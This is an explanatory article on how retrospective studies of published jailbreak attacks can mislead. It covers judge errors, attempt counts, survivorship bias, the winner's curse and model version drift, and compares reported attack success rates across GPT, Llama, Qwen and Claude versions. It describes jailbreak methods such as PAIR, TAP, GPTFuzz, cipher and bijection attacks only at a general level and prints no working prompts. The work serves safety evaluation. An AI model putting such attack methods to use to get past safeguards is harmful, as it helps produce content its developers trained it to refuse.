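# Survivorship bias and model version drift in retrospective studies of published jailbreak attacks

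## What a retrospective jailbreak study measures

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a chat model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a phishing email or instructions for a crime. Researchers and hobbyists have published many jailbreaks, including role-play scenarios, translation into less common languages, strings of characters found by automated search, and programs in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another model answers it. These publications usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly how often the attack worked.

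A retrospective study reruns published jailbreak attacks on current models, or re-analyses the old results, and compares the success rates. If an attack succeeded 90% of the time in its original paper and succeeds 20% of the time now, models may have become safer. But the two measurements usually differ in more than the model, and much of the work of reading such a study is finding out what else changed.

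Researchers have practical reasons to retest published jailbreak attacks. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether successive versions of a model stay vulnerable to earlier attacks, which a test of a single version cannot show. Another reason, given in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), is that a reported level of robustness soon goes out of date because people retune and combine old attacks and because evaluation settings vary from paper to paper. The paper presents a system that turns attack papers into runnable code, and uses it to run 30 published attacks on 10 models under one procedure.

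Retrospective studies also differ in what they re-run. A fixed prompt is an attack text that the researcher replays unchanged on a later model. An adaptive attack is a procedure that starts afresh against each model and adjusts to its responses. A fixed prompt is fitted to its original target, the model version on which the attack was new. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) points out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do to a defended one. Similarly, replaying an old prompt on a new model gives only a lower bound on what such an attacker could do to the new model.

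### Requests, attempts and the judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a common version of the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of harmful requests for which a judge accepts at least one response in up to K attempts. A study can also report the share of attempts that succeed, so it has to specify which rate it reports. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and the judge accepts one response for each of 50 requests and none for the other 50. The attack scores 50% by requests and 5% by attempts.

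More attempts raise the success rate even when the attack doesn't improve. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is about 60% over 90 attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. One attack, which varies the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, scored 89% based on the best of 392 responses to each request. The other, which appends a machine-optimised string to the request, scored 31% based on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

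A success rate needs an unattacked baseline, which is the rate of harmful responses to the same requests sent without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and counted a success on 83% of them. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, under a similar but not identical judge. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Nguyen and colleagues saw a comparable jump with a different set of 50 requests. With a language model as judge, they counted no successes when they sent Llama 2 each request once, and successes on half of the requests when they sent each 100 times.

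The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. The crudest judge checks for a list of refusal phrases and counts any response that contains none of them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases by this rule, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers also read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

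Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time. It wrongly passed 64.2% of the harmless responses and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. A judge built on Llama 3 agreed 90.7% of the time, with errors of 11.6% and 5.5%. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a rate measured on single responses:

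measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge accepts) × (true rate) + (share of failures that the judge accepts) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack works on 20% of requests. With the error rates from Chao and colleagues, the measured success rate would be about 70% using phrase matching and about 28% using the Llama 3 judge. Those error rates may not apply to other models and attacks, but they show roughly how large the measurement error can be.

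Better judges do not remove this problem entirely, because they also differ over what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used judges, attributes part of the difficulty of comparing papers to this disagreement. One of the six, *JailMeter* (2026), counts a response as a success only if it takes up the malicious intent and answers the question completely. A response that contains no refusal phrases can still fail both requirements.

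### Which attacks stay on the record

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the attacks that passed a filter, such as success, publication, popularity or working code. If 200 people each try a role-play prompt and only the ten who get an answer post their prompts online, someone who later collects those prompts will think role-play nearly always works, when it worked for one person in twenty.

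Chao and colleagues noted that by 2024, authors had kept many jailbreak prompts private and some crowd-sourced collections had gone offline. This further limits a study that starts from the public record to prompts that were released and are still available.

A published rate can be too high even when no prompts are missing, because of the winner's curse. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate its true value, so a repeat measurement will usually be lower.

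### Models that stay and models that change

Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep the files and run them years later, so the original target of an attack remains available for testing. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2026 with Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023. Recreating the old experiment also requires matching the sampling settings and any system prompt. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to their own equipment and did not set out to reproduce the original scores.

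A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users reach it through a website or an API. The provider can change it or switch it off. Version drift is a change in the behaviour of a model or its safeguards between two tests run under the same product or model name.

The standard example of version drift is an arithmetic test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime. The March 2023 version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. The June version had mostly stopped working through the steps that the prompt asked for, and it called almost every number composite. It also answered fewer sensitive questions. A similar change in how a model follows instructions could plausibly stop a jailbreak that depends on elaborate instructions, even if nobody had fixed a safety weakness.

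Only some of these changes show up in a model's name. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version without the user changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved its `chat-latest` alias to a new model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes auto-updated aliases for Gemini that work the same way. A dated snapshot is a model version that has a fixed identifier and is supposed to stay the same until the provider withdraws it.

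A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, identifies one fixed version. Even a fixed version can behave differently over time, because Anthropic keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) constant but can change the safety classifiers, request routing and sampling logic around the model. The classifiers matter most for a jailbreak study, since one of them may block an attack that would still work on the model itself.

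Liu and colleagues borrow the distinction between upgrades and updates from software engineering. An upgrade is a new version or a major improvement, such as the move from `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` to `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`. An update is a smaller change within a version, sometimes made without notice. In their tests, upgrades did not consistently make models more robust.

Whether a model change counts as an upgrade or an update can depend on the model name a researcher used. The alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` pointed to the snapshot `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` until 16 February 2024, and to `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` after that. Anyone comparing the two snapshots would call this an upgrade, but Liu and colleagues, who were running weekly tests through the alias, recorded it as an update. If a jailbreak paper names only the alias and doesn't give its test dates, readers can't be sure which snapshot it tested.

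Even a carefully recorded model snapshot is available only for a limited time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down `gpt-4-0314` on 26 March 2026 and scheduled `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4-0613` for shutdown on 23 October. Chao and colleagues included `gpt-4-0613` among their six judges, so its withdrawal removes a judge as well as a target.

### Splitting a fall into three gaps

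Four rates are enough to set out what may lie behind a fall. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Rate | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| P | The published rate | 90% |
| A | The true rate on the original model, under the original conditions and the old scoring | 78% |
| B | The rate on the original model under the new scoring | 55% |
| C | The re-tested rate, on the new model under the new scoring | 20% |

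The fall from the published rate to the re-tested rate is then

P − C = (P − A) + (A − B) + (B − C)

The equation holds for any values because A and B cancel out. P − A is the selection gap, the amount by which selection and chance raised the published figure above the true value. A − B is the scoring gap, which covers both the judge and the rule for counting attempts. B − C is the version gap, the effect of replacing the old model with a new one.

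In the example, the attack's success rate falls 70 points, from 90% to 20%. Re-running the attack on the original model gives 78%, so selection and chance account for 12 points of the drop. Re-scoring those results by the new method gives 55%, which accounts for another 23. The remaining 35 points, half of the total, come from the change of model. A reader who saw only the first and last figures would attribute the whole drop to the new model.

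In practice, a re-run only estimates A. With 100 requests and one attempt at each, a measured rate of 78% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a selection gap of 12 points could easily be 6 or 18. A gap can also be negative, for instance if the new judge is more lenient than the old one, and a negative gap can cancel out part of a positive one. The requests have to stay the same throughout, because changing them adds a difference that none of the three terms describes.

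The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the new model scores 50% under the old scoring, changing the model first gives a version gap of 28 points and a scoring gap of 30, where the original order gave 35 and 23. Both pairs sum to 58. The identity follows a convention of measuring the scoring gap on the old model, and a study that departs from it should report that.

Even when the same judge scores both models, the measured gap between versions can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. An old and a new model that refuse in different styles could produce a similar gap even if they were equally safe.

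Separating the gaps requires either rerunning the attack on the original model or re-scoring its saved responses. Without either, only P and C remain, and a fall from P to C can be read in three ways. Models may have become safer, in which case the attack would still do much better on the original model than on the new one under the same scoring. The published rate may have been too high because of selection, chance or generous scoring, in which case a careful repeat on the original model would also fall well short of it. Or the original model may no longer exist, in which case nobody can retest the published rate or divide the fall between the other two explanations.

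## The case that old attacks fail because models have become safer

Developers have had several years to work on jailbreaks. Because attack papers are public, a developer can train its next model to refuse prompts that worked on the last one and add a filter to catch what the training misses. If these defenses work, an old attack should succeed less often on each new release, and most of the drop from its published success rate to its re-tested rate should be version gap, the part caused by changing the model.

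### Safety training and filters under test

The best evidence that safer models can make old attacks fail comes from experiments that change only a model's safety measures. Liu and colleagues took Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it further on about 20,000 safety examples. They attacked it before and after this training with three automated methods. GPTFuzz randomly alters human-written jailbreak templates. PAIR has one model rewrite a request while another judges the target's responses. TAP works like PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once and screens each prompt before sending it.

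After the extra training, the model's refusal rate rose from 13.7% to 43.8% under GPTFuzz, from 16.9% to 86.3% under PAIR, and from 15.6% to 90.6% under TAP. Its refusal rate for plain requests rose from 31.2% to 81.2%. The training also reduced its accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews from 83.8% to 52.2%.

Filters can have a similar effect without any change to the model. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) ran four attacks on ten models, without protection and with each of three defences. Llama Guard, a classifier that checks prompts and responses, cut the success rate of GPTFuzz on Llama 3.1 8B from 89% to 17%. A safety instruction added to the prompt cut the success rate of ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a story or another task, from 52% to 1% on GPT-4 Turbo. The third defence, which scrambles or rephrases the input, was less reliable. With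 this defence, GPTFuzz's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 16% to 27%.

So developers can make known attacks fail more often, sometimes much more often. Researchers have to test successive releases to find out whether developers have done so.

### Falling rates on newer models

*JailMeter*, published in July 2026, has the broadest results in favour of steady progress. It reproduced 11 published methods, including hand-written role-play, requests disguised as code, and conversations that escalate over several turns. It applied each method to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting 660 prompts on four Llama and eight GPT models. Jailbreak Foundry ran more methods, but JailMeter is designed to compare models by release date, with one chart for each family. Overall, success rates are lower for newer models, and the trend is clearest within a family.

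The same judge scored all the responses, so a change of scoring rule can't explain the differences between models, but the choice of prompts might explain some of those differences. When a method needed a model to attack or to help write prompts, the researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini. Prompts tuned to Llama 2 have an advantage on that model, so they would score lower on later Llama models even if attacks tuned to those models worked just as well.

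The judge is a small model trained to imitate a slower system of several cooperating models. It agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 responses, but those responses all came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge's accuracy on responses from other models is less certain.

The paper attributes only part of the fall to safer models. Several methods scored far below the rates in their original papers, and the researchers explain this by differences in scoring. These methods reword or split up the harmful question, often repeatedly, and can change it so much that the target model answers a harmless question instead. An older judge might count that answer as a success. None of the 330 labelled responses contained a stock refusal phrase, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that only 73 fully answered the original question. According to *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks,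 developers often use their own scoring methods when comparing their attacks with others.

JailMeter also found that attacks can succeed less often on small models than on large ones because small models fail to follow a complicated jailbreak. They give irrelevant answers, which the judge correctly marks as failures. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is not capable enough to follow the jailbreak.

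Liu and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 7B: the base version, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation or refuse requests, and the chat version, which had safety training. The base model had a refusal rate of 99.4% on plain requests. Under TAP, its rate was 91.2%, compared with 55.6% for the chat version. Probably the base model rambled rather than refused, and the scoring counted anything that was not a harmful answer as a refusal.

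Differences in capability can bias comparisons between older and newer models in either direction. Newer models usually follow instructions better, which should help a complicated jailbreak succeed. If its success rate falls anyway, the drop may understate the improvement in safety. A study that compares an older large model with a newer small one may overstate the improvement, because the smaller model may be less able to follow the jailbreak's instructions.

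### Counting old jailbreaks that still work

A simpler way to track progress is to collect jailbreaks and count how many work on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports such a count from 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other security flaws. Its catalogue held 130 jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on its successor, Opus 4.8, and 11 that worked on the newer Claude Fable 5.

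The firm ran its catalogue on Fable 5 the day the model was released. Anthropic then disabled the model on 12 June 2026, citing a US government export-control directive. Hall describes the 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut testing short, but also writes that the firm got its run in before access ended. If the run was complete, the three counts may be comparable, and the lost time would mainly have been spent looking for new jailbreaks. If it was incomplete, some of the last drop is an artefact of the shortened testing. The post gives no testing times for the two Opus models, so it's unclear whether the counts are comparable.

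It also leaves out the size of the catalogue, the number of attempts per jailbreak and the rule for deciding that one worked. Without the size, readers can't turn 130 or 11 into a success rate. Hall calls the two Opus models the predecessors of Fable 5, but Fable is a separate product line and may have different safeguards around it.

0DIN's post advertises the firm's scanner, which tests models against known attacks, and invites readers to request a trial. The firm therefore has a reason to stress that even the newest model can be broken, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline, which Hall credits to Anthropic.

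The larger difficulty is that 0DIN collects techniques that have worked, which makes its catalogue a clear case of survivorship bias. Suppose that researchers try 1,000 techniques on an old model and the firm keeps the 100 that work. A new model is exactly as easy to break, so 100 of the original 1,000 work on it too, but its weak spots are somewhat different and only 40 techniques work on both models. When the firm reruns its collection, it counts 40 successes. The count has dropped by 60% although the new model is no safer, because the firm didn't keep the 60 techniques that failed on the old model but work on the new one.

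A count like this will almost always shrink. It could rise if the firm added new techniques between tests, or if jailbreaks collected from another company's models happened to work on the new one. Otherwise, the count reflects old attacks that stop working but not new ones that succeed.

Still, selection alone would probably make the loss rate fall over time, because the techniques that survive one change of model tend to be more general and so should be more likely to survive the next. In 0DIN's figures, the loss rate instead rises from 30% between the two Opus models to 88% between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A real improvement in the model or its safeguards is a plausible explanation for the rise, as are the interrupted test and the change of product.

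### Releases that resisted less than the one before

If models became safer with each release, refusals should rise from each version to the next. Liu and colleagues tested this in a study first released in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. It covers ten versions of GPT, 13 of Llama and ten of Qwen. They attacked the models with GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, ran each test three times and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

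The table gives refusal rates for the GPT models, so a higher number means a more resistant model. The last column gives the rate for the same requests without an attack.

| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 0613 | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, 1106 | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5, 0125 | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, 0613 | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 53.7% |
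| GPT-4, 1106 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4, 0125 | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4, 0409 | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, 0513 | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o, 0806 | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o, 1120 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% | 71.9% |

GPT-3.5 became much more resistant to jailbreaks in version 1106, from November 2023, but lost most of that gain in version 0125 two months later. GPT-4 improved twice, then became less resistant in version 0409, with the largest decline under GPTFuzz. Of the three models, only GPT-4o improved against every attack with each new version. Liu and colleagues expected this improvement because jailbreaks were such a prominent topic in 2024 that OpenAI was bound to work on them.

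Version 1106 resisted jailbreaks well, but it was by far the worst GPT-3.5 version at ordinary classification tasks. On film reviews, it scored 18.9%, against 87.4% for the version before and 74.2% for the one after. The researchers found that it often ignored the requested answer format. They suggest that new safety systems at OpenAI may have caused the poor results, although they could not check this on a closed model. The same failure to follow instructions may have helped it withstand elaborate jailbreaks. But version 1106 also refused every plain request, so at least part of its resistance was probably real.

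Comparing the last column with the others shows that between versions 0613 and 0125, GPT-3.5 became much better at refusing plain requests but hardly any better at refusing under attack. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused more often under TAP than with no attack.

The Llama results depend on which models one counts. Refusals rose in four of six comparisons between the chat version of Llama 2 and the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, and fell in two. At the smaller size, for example, the refusal rate rose from 43.1% to 58.8% under PAIR but fell from 76.2% to 68.1% under GPTFuzz. The paper's harsher assessment of Llama 3 also includes the base models, whose scores are hard to interpret. Newer versions of the 7B Qwen model resisted attacks better, but the newest 32B model did worse than its predecessors, and the 72B models did not improve.

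Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly from late January 2024. Weekly testing might catch small unannounced changes, but these tests did not include jailbreaks. The researchers did not have time to repeat every attack each week, so they tested only misclassification, in which altered wording leads a model to label a text wrongly.

Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about newer versions, using 500 samples per attack and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested GPTFuzz, ReNeLLM, an attack that encodes the request in a cipher, and Jailbroken, which shows the model examples of bad behaviour. The table lists attack success rates on the unprotected models, so a higher number is worse here. Each cell gives the older model first.

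| Attack | Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B to Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 77% to 57% | 1% to 56% | 51% to 71% | 83% to 71% |
| GPTFuzz | 16% to 89% | 35% to 41% | 88% to 97% | 39% to 44% |
| Jailbroken | 12% to 28% | 15% to 30% | 47% to 42% | 30% to 15% |
| ReNeLLM | 52% to 77% | 61% to 75% | 81% to 87% | 95% to 52% |

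The success rate went up in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Wei and colleagues describe Llama 2 as safer than Llama 3.1 against all the attacks, but their figures include an exception, the cipher attack on the smaller models. They suggest that developers trade some refusals for helpfulness when they tune a new model. Like JailMeter, they also point out that some small models cannot follow a complicated attack. That could account for part of the jump from 16% to 89%, if Llama 3.1 8B carries out long instructions better than Llama 2 7B did.

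These results are difficult to reconcile with JailMeter's finding that rates fall within the Llama family, but the studies used different attacks and judges. Liu and colleagues took their judging prompt from JailbreakRadar. When JailMeter's researchers tested JailbreakRadar's judge on their 330 labelled responses, it correctly identified 72 of the 73 successes but also counted 233 of the 257 failures as successes. They ran it on GPT-4o mini, and it may behave differently on GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues used. But a judge that lenient mostly measures whether a model is willing to respond, while JailMeter measures whether the model supplies harmful content. A new model that goes along with a role-play but supplies nothing harmful would look vulnerable on the first measure and resistant on the second.

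### How the first and last versions decide the result

Many retrospective studies compare only two models, an old one and a new one, and the result can depend greatly on which two. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the GPT-3.5 versions had refusal rates of 22.7%, 43.7% and 25.6%, averaged over the three attacks. A study of the first two versions would find that resistance had nearly doubled, while a study of the last two would find a loss of 18 points. A study of the first and last would find a gain of 3 points, which could easily be described as no change.

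GPT-4's average rose from 44.4% to 52.7% and then to 66.8% in January 2024, a gain of 22 points. By April it had fallen to 49.7%, 5 points above where it started.

GPT-4o's refusal rate rose steadily from 17.9% to 37.5%. But its first version came out a month after the last GPT-4 version in the table and refused far less often. Even its third version refused less often than any version of GPT-4. Whether OpenAI's models became safer during 2024 therefore depends on whether one treats GPT-4o as the successor to GPT-4 or as a new product.

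The choice of measure can reverse a ranking too. Liu and colleagues also calculate a performance drop rate, which is the share of a model's ordinary refusals that an attack removes:

drop rate = (refusal rate without attack − refusal rate under attack) / refusal rate without attack

Under PAIR, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 refused 68.1% of requests and the April version refused 63.4%. The April version had a smaller drop rate, 8.7% against 19.9%, because it also refused fewer requests without the attack, so the smaller drop rate does not show that it was more robust.

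The evidence against steady progress is also getting old. The newest GPT version that Liu and colleagues tested dates from November 2024, and the newest that Wei and colleagues tested was GPT-4 Turbo. Their results show that a later version isn't necessarily safer, but they don't rule out a large improvement since then, and 0DIN's count for Fable 5 is at least consistent with one.

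## The case that published success rates were selected to be high

A published success rate can fall on re-test even if the model has not changed. Researchers try many attacks and settings and mostly publish the ones that did well. Some of those did well partly by luck, and others happened to suit one particular model.

If luck raised a published success rate, a careful re-run on the original model will give a lower one, and the difference counts towards the selection gap, P − A. A close fit between the attack and the original model is harder to detect. It raises the attack's true success rate on that model, so a re-run there gives the same high figure. The rate drops only when the model changes, and the drop counts towards the version gap, B − C, where it looks like an improvement in safety.

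### Five filters

By the time a retrospective study re-runs an attack, the attack has usually passed through several of these filters.

| Filter | What goes missing | Likely effect on the study |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers don't write up failed attacks | Attacks with low success rates | Exaggerates the decline |
| Authors report their best configuration | Settings that scored lower | Exaggerates the decline |
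| Online communities repost prompts that work | Prompts that failed or that few people noticed | Mostly exaggerates the decline |
| Strong attacks stay private with bug bounty programmes and government testers | Attacks that may still work | Understates present vulnerability |
| Re-testers keep attacks that have usable code or belong to a common dataset | Attacks that are hard to run or don't fit the format | Could go either way |

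Unpublished failures and best-case reporting make attacks look stronger than they were. Studies of published attacks also miss the ones kept private, so they underestimate attackers. The same study can therefore use an old success rate that is too high and a set of current attacks that is too weak.

### Attacks that nobody wrote up

No one appears to have published a count of how many attempted jailbreaks go unreported. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects some of it. One study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. In psychology, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers in a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Psychologists may save that format for riskier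 hypotheses, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

Research on machine learning methods for fluid equations is closer to jailbreak research. In a review of 82 articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline.

This selection could be stronger or weaker in jailbreak research than in these fields. A failed prompt takes a few seconds and rarely seems worth reporting, so the unrecorded share of attempts is probably very large. But people who build defences have a reason to publish an attack's failure, because it is evidence that their defence works. Failures of well-known attacks therefore do get published, though an attack that never worked for its inventor probably won't be.

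### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a team builds 20 variants of an attack by changing the wording of a template. Each variant has a true success rate of 40%, and the team tests each one on 50 requests, with one attempt per request. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 independent results lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The best variant should therefore score about 40 + 1.87 × 6.9, or 53%, and the team publishes that figure. Someone who repeats the test on the same model with the same judge should expect 40%. The rate has fallen by 13 points although neither the attack nor the model has changed.

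If twenty teams each test one variant and only the team with the best result writes a paper, the published success rate will be the same 53%. That team will have reported everything it did and cannot know that its figure is too high.

The size of the error depends on how many variants researchers compare and how many requests they test each one on. The table gives the expected score of the highest-scoring variant when every variant has a true success rate of 40%.

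| Requests | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| 100 | 46% | 49% | 52% |
| 400 | 43% | 45% | 46% |

These figures assume that all requests are equally hard. If half of them succeed 10% of the time and the other half 70%, the average is still 40%, but results vary less from run to run, and the best of 20 variants should score about 50% on 50 requests. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, scores don't vary by chance and there is no winner's curse. The error also shrinks when the variants really differ in strength, because the top score is then partly due to a stronger variant.

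Chance alone can't explain the largest falls. A published rate of 90% could be the best result from 20 variants that each have a true rate of about 79%, again tested on 50 requests. Selection would then account for 11 points, so if a re-test gives 20%, most of the 70-point fall must have another cause.

### How much the configuration matters

Real variants of an attack often differ a great deal. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that authors publish two further figures alongside their best success rate. One is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

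VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The best and mean cover all the configurations the authors tested. The VSM is 0 if every configuration does equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. The other figure, Union Coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

Maple and colleagues calculated both for two attacks, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. For PAIR, they combined three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, which gave nine configurations. For bijection learning, which teaches the model an invented code and then sends the request in that code, they combined six versions of the code with six settings for the number of worked examples, which gave 36 configurations.

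| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The VSM depends heavily on which configurations one includes. On Mistral, most of PAIR's VSM of 0.43 comes from the versions with one or two rounds of rewriting, which score lower because they make fewer attempts. The VSM is 0.14 among the three templates at three rounds. For bijection learning on Mistral, leaving out the five versions of the code that rarely worked reduces the VSM from 0.80 to 0.19.

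The remaining version of the code leaves every letter unchanged, so the model receives the request in plain text after some unusual examples. Maple and colleagues don't report how often Mistral answers these requests without the attack, so some of the 81% may be requests it would have answered anyway.

A high VSM does not by itself indicate luck. The same PAIR template scored highest at every depth on both models, which would rarely happen by chance. Luck is a more plausible factor in the bijection results for Qwen3. Six configurations that differed only in the number of worked examples scored 37%, 33%, 37%, 52%, 39% and 39%, and there is no obvious reason for the fourth to score so much higher than the others.

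The same experiment also shows how closely a configuration can fit one model. The bijection configuration that scored 81% on Mistral scored 1% on Llama 3.1, where the best configuration scored 17%. Reusing the Mistral configuration on Llama would show a fall of 80 percentage points, while using the best configuration for each model would show a fall of 64. The 16-point difference would come from tuning the attack to Mistral instead of Llama. The two models are unrelated, and Llama was much harder to attack either way.

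Some papers do report results for several configurations. Maple and colleagues cite a paper on an attack that disguises requests as code. Changing the programming language raised the attack's success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%, but the paper's abstract gives a single best-case figure.

The number of attempts is also part of the configuration, and it can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites the request in five separate searches, and 32% for a fictional scenario with one response per request. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search, its rate fell to 16%, and when they gave the fictional scenario five responses, its rate rose to 66%. Researchers presenting either attack could have chosen a comparison in which it won.

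### Prompts that work only some of the time

Selection also acts on individual prompts. An automated attack often tries one version of a request after another and stops when the judge accepts a response. A prompt that works only half the time can therefore count as a success, then fail in about half of later replays, even on the same model.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) motivate their study with their own test of an attack that had a published success rate of 80% on a recent closed model. They used the attack to produce a prompt for an open model, and the prompt succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts.

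The two figures are compatible. They come from different models, and the first is a share of requests while the second is a share of attempts, so the published rate doesn't predict how often a saved prompt will work.

The researchers then ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They had the judge assess each result ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came entirely from the judge.

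Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that judging each response only once inflates success rates. But requiring ten unanimous verdicts can only lower the count, so a lower rate does not show that the original was too high. In one of their examples, seven of ten responses are clearly harmful, and the judge accepts each of the other three half the time. Judging each response once gives a rate between 70% and 100%, averaging 85%, while requiring ten unanimous verdicts almost always gives 70%. Whether 85% is too high depends on how one thinks a borderline response should count. The experiment is better evidence that two careful studies of the same responses can get very different rates.

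The paper also gives its sample size as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, with five runs per prompt. If 10 is correct, each rate is based on 50 runs and has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

When the researchers kept a prompt only after ten consecutive successes, instead of one, the share that later passed ten unanimous verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. The looser rule had therefore let in many prompts that could not repeat their success. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, could try up to 10,000 altered versions of a request. A later study that replays the successful version leaves out all the failures that came before it.

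*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) dealt with this variation by generating ten responses to every prompt. It scored each response from 0 to 1 and called the mean score the prompt's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. A test with a single response would miss that prompt nine times out of ten, while a study that reports only the best response would make it look as good as a prompt that works every time.

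In tests of 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models, a prompt's strength on one model helped to predict whether it would work on another. The prediction was better when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless text. If the same holds for successive versions of a model, a prompt that was published because of one lucky response is less likely than a strong prompt to work on the next version. A new version that represents text differently may also resist some old attacks without being any safer against new ones.

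Setting a hosted model's sampling randomness to zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable result either. Monteuuis and colleagues used that setting to send 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Popular prompts and private ones

Many hand-written jailbreaks reach researchers through websites and forums, where people see the ones that are popular. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to test jailbreak detectors, using archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. From 188 snapshots taken between February and December 2023, they kept 76 prompts that work in a single turn and can carry any harmful request.

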